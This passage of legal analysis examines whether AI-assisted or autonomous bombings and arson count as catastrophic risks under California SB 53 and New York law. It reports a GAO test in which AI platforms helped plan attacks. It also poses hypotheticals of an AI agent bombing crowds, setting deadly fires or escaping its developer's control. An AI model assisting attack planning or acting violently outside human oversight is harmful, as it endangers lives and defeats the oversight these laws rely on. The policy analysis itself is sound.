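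GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet. A developer could quote this to claim the public-information exclusion. But GAO also found that the platforms finished in hours what could have taken weeks or months, and could suggest methods that basic research would not readily have uncovered. Facts scattered across many websites are not obviously "substantially similar" to a complete plan for a particular place and date.

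However, an assistant who collects public documents quickly is useful without being an expert. Suggesting a method the attacker would have missed is closer to the ordinary meaning of "expert-level assistance".

GAO's tests have limits as evidence. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. GAO also agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. The results still make it hard for a large developer to argue that AI help with bombings is unforeseeable. However, foreseeability alone does not create a duty under the state laws, because their list of weapons does not include bombs, drones, or firearms.

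### If a model had helped in Oklahoma City or Boston

Suppose that McVeigh had relied on a frontier model for expert-level advice unavailable elsewhere. His attack killed more than three times as many people as the threshold requires, in one explosion, but it would fall outside the state definition only because of the weapon type. The federal government could have executed him for using a weapon of mass destruction, yet the model's developer would not have had to report the attack to either state as a catastrophic risk that had materialized.

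The Boston attack would also fail on weapon type alone if enough of the injuries were serious. Otherwise it would fail on casualties too.

The assumption about information favors the argument for including explosives. McVeigh and Tsarnaev built or used their bombs without AI, so at least some of the necessary knowledge was already available to them. A developer facing a similar case today could argue that its model had repeated public information, even if a court decided that "chemical" included explosives.

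### A model that acts without human oversight

The weapons clause covers help that a model gives to someone else, while the autonomous-conduct clause covers certain acts by the model itself, including murder and assault, regardless of the weapon. If an AI agent carried out a truck bombing without meaningful human oversight and killed 60 people, the attack would count under the autonomous-conduct clause even though the bomb was conventional.

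Neither *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) nor *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* includes arson or the destruction of property with explosives in its list of crimes. The table applies the clause to attacks that a model carries out deliberately and without human oversight.

| What the model does | Is it covered by the autonomous-conduct clause? |
|---|---|
| Bombs a crowd, killing 60 people | Yes, as murder |
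| Bombs a crowd, seriously injuring 60 people but killing nobody | Yes, as assault |
| Sets a fire that destroys $2 billion of homes and kills one resident | Probably, as murder |
| Burns or blows up $2 billion of empty buildings, hurting nobody | No |
| Hacks industrial equipment to start the same fire | Probably, as a cyberattack |

The fire that kills one resident probably counts because of the felony-murder rule. In both California and New York, a death caused during arson can be murder even if the arsonist did not intend to kill anyone. The murder does not have to account for all of the harm, so a single death can bring a fire within the definition if the property damage alone meets the threshold.

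A fire in an occupied building might still be an assault even if no one dies. California treats an attempt to injure someone as assault if the attacker is able to carry it out, while New York generally requires an actual injury. The clause does not specify which state's criminal law applies, so the two states might treat a fire differently if everyone escaped unharmed.

The most difficult question is what a court should assume about intent. Murder and assault usually depend on a person's state of mind. The clause avoids the question of whether a model has one by treating the conduct as if a human had committed it, but it does not specify what that human knew or wanted. If a model managing a factory started a deadly fire through an ordinary error, the human equivalent would probably be an accident or, at worst, a less serious form of homicide than murder, and the clause lists neither. If the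 model's records showed that it had started the fire to kill people, a court could much more easily call the conduct murder.

Human involvement could also take an attack outside the clause. If someone tells an AI agent to bomb a building and then leaves it to work, the clause should still apply, because he set the agent's goal but did not supervise its conduct. If he approves every step, however, he has exercised meaningful oversight, even though he did so to make sure that people died. The developer could then argue that the model was only assisting a human bomber, and the case would depend on the weapons clause, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons.

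The remaining item in the definition covers a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Because this item does not list particular crimes, it could include even the burning of empty buildings if the damage passed $1 billion. The omission of arson matters most when a user tells a model to start a fire and leaves it to act alone, but the model stays within the user's control.
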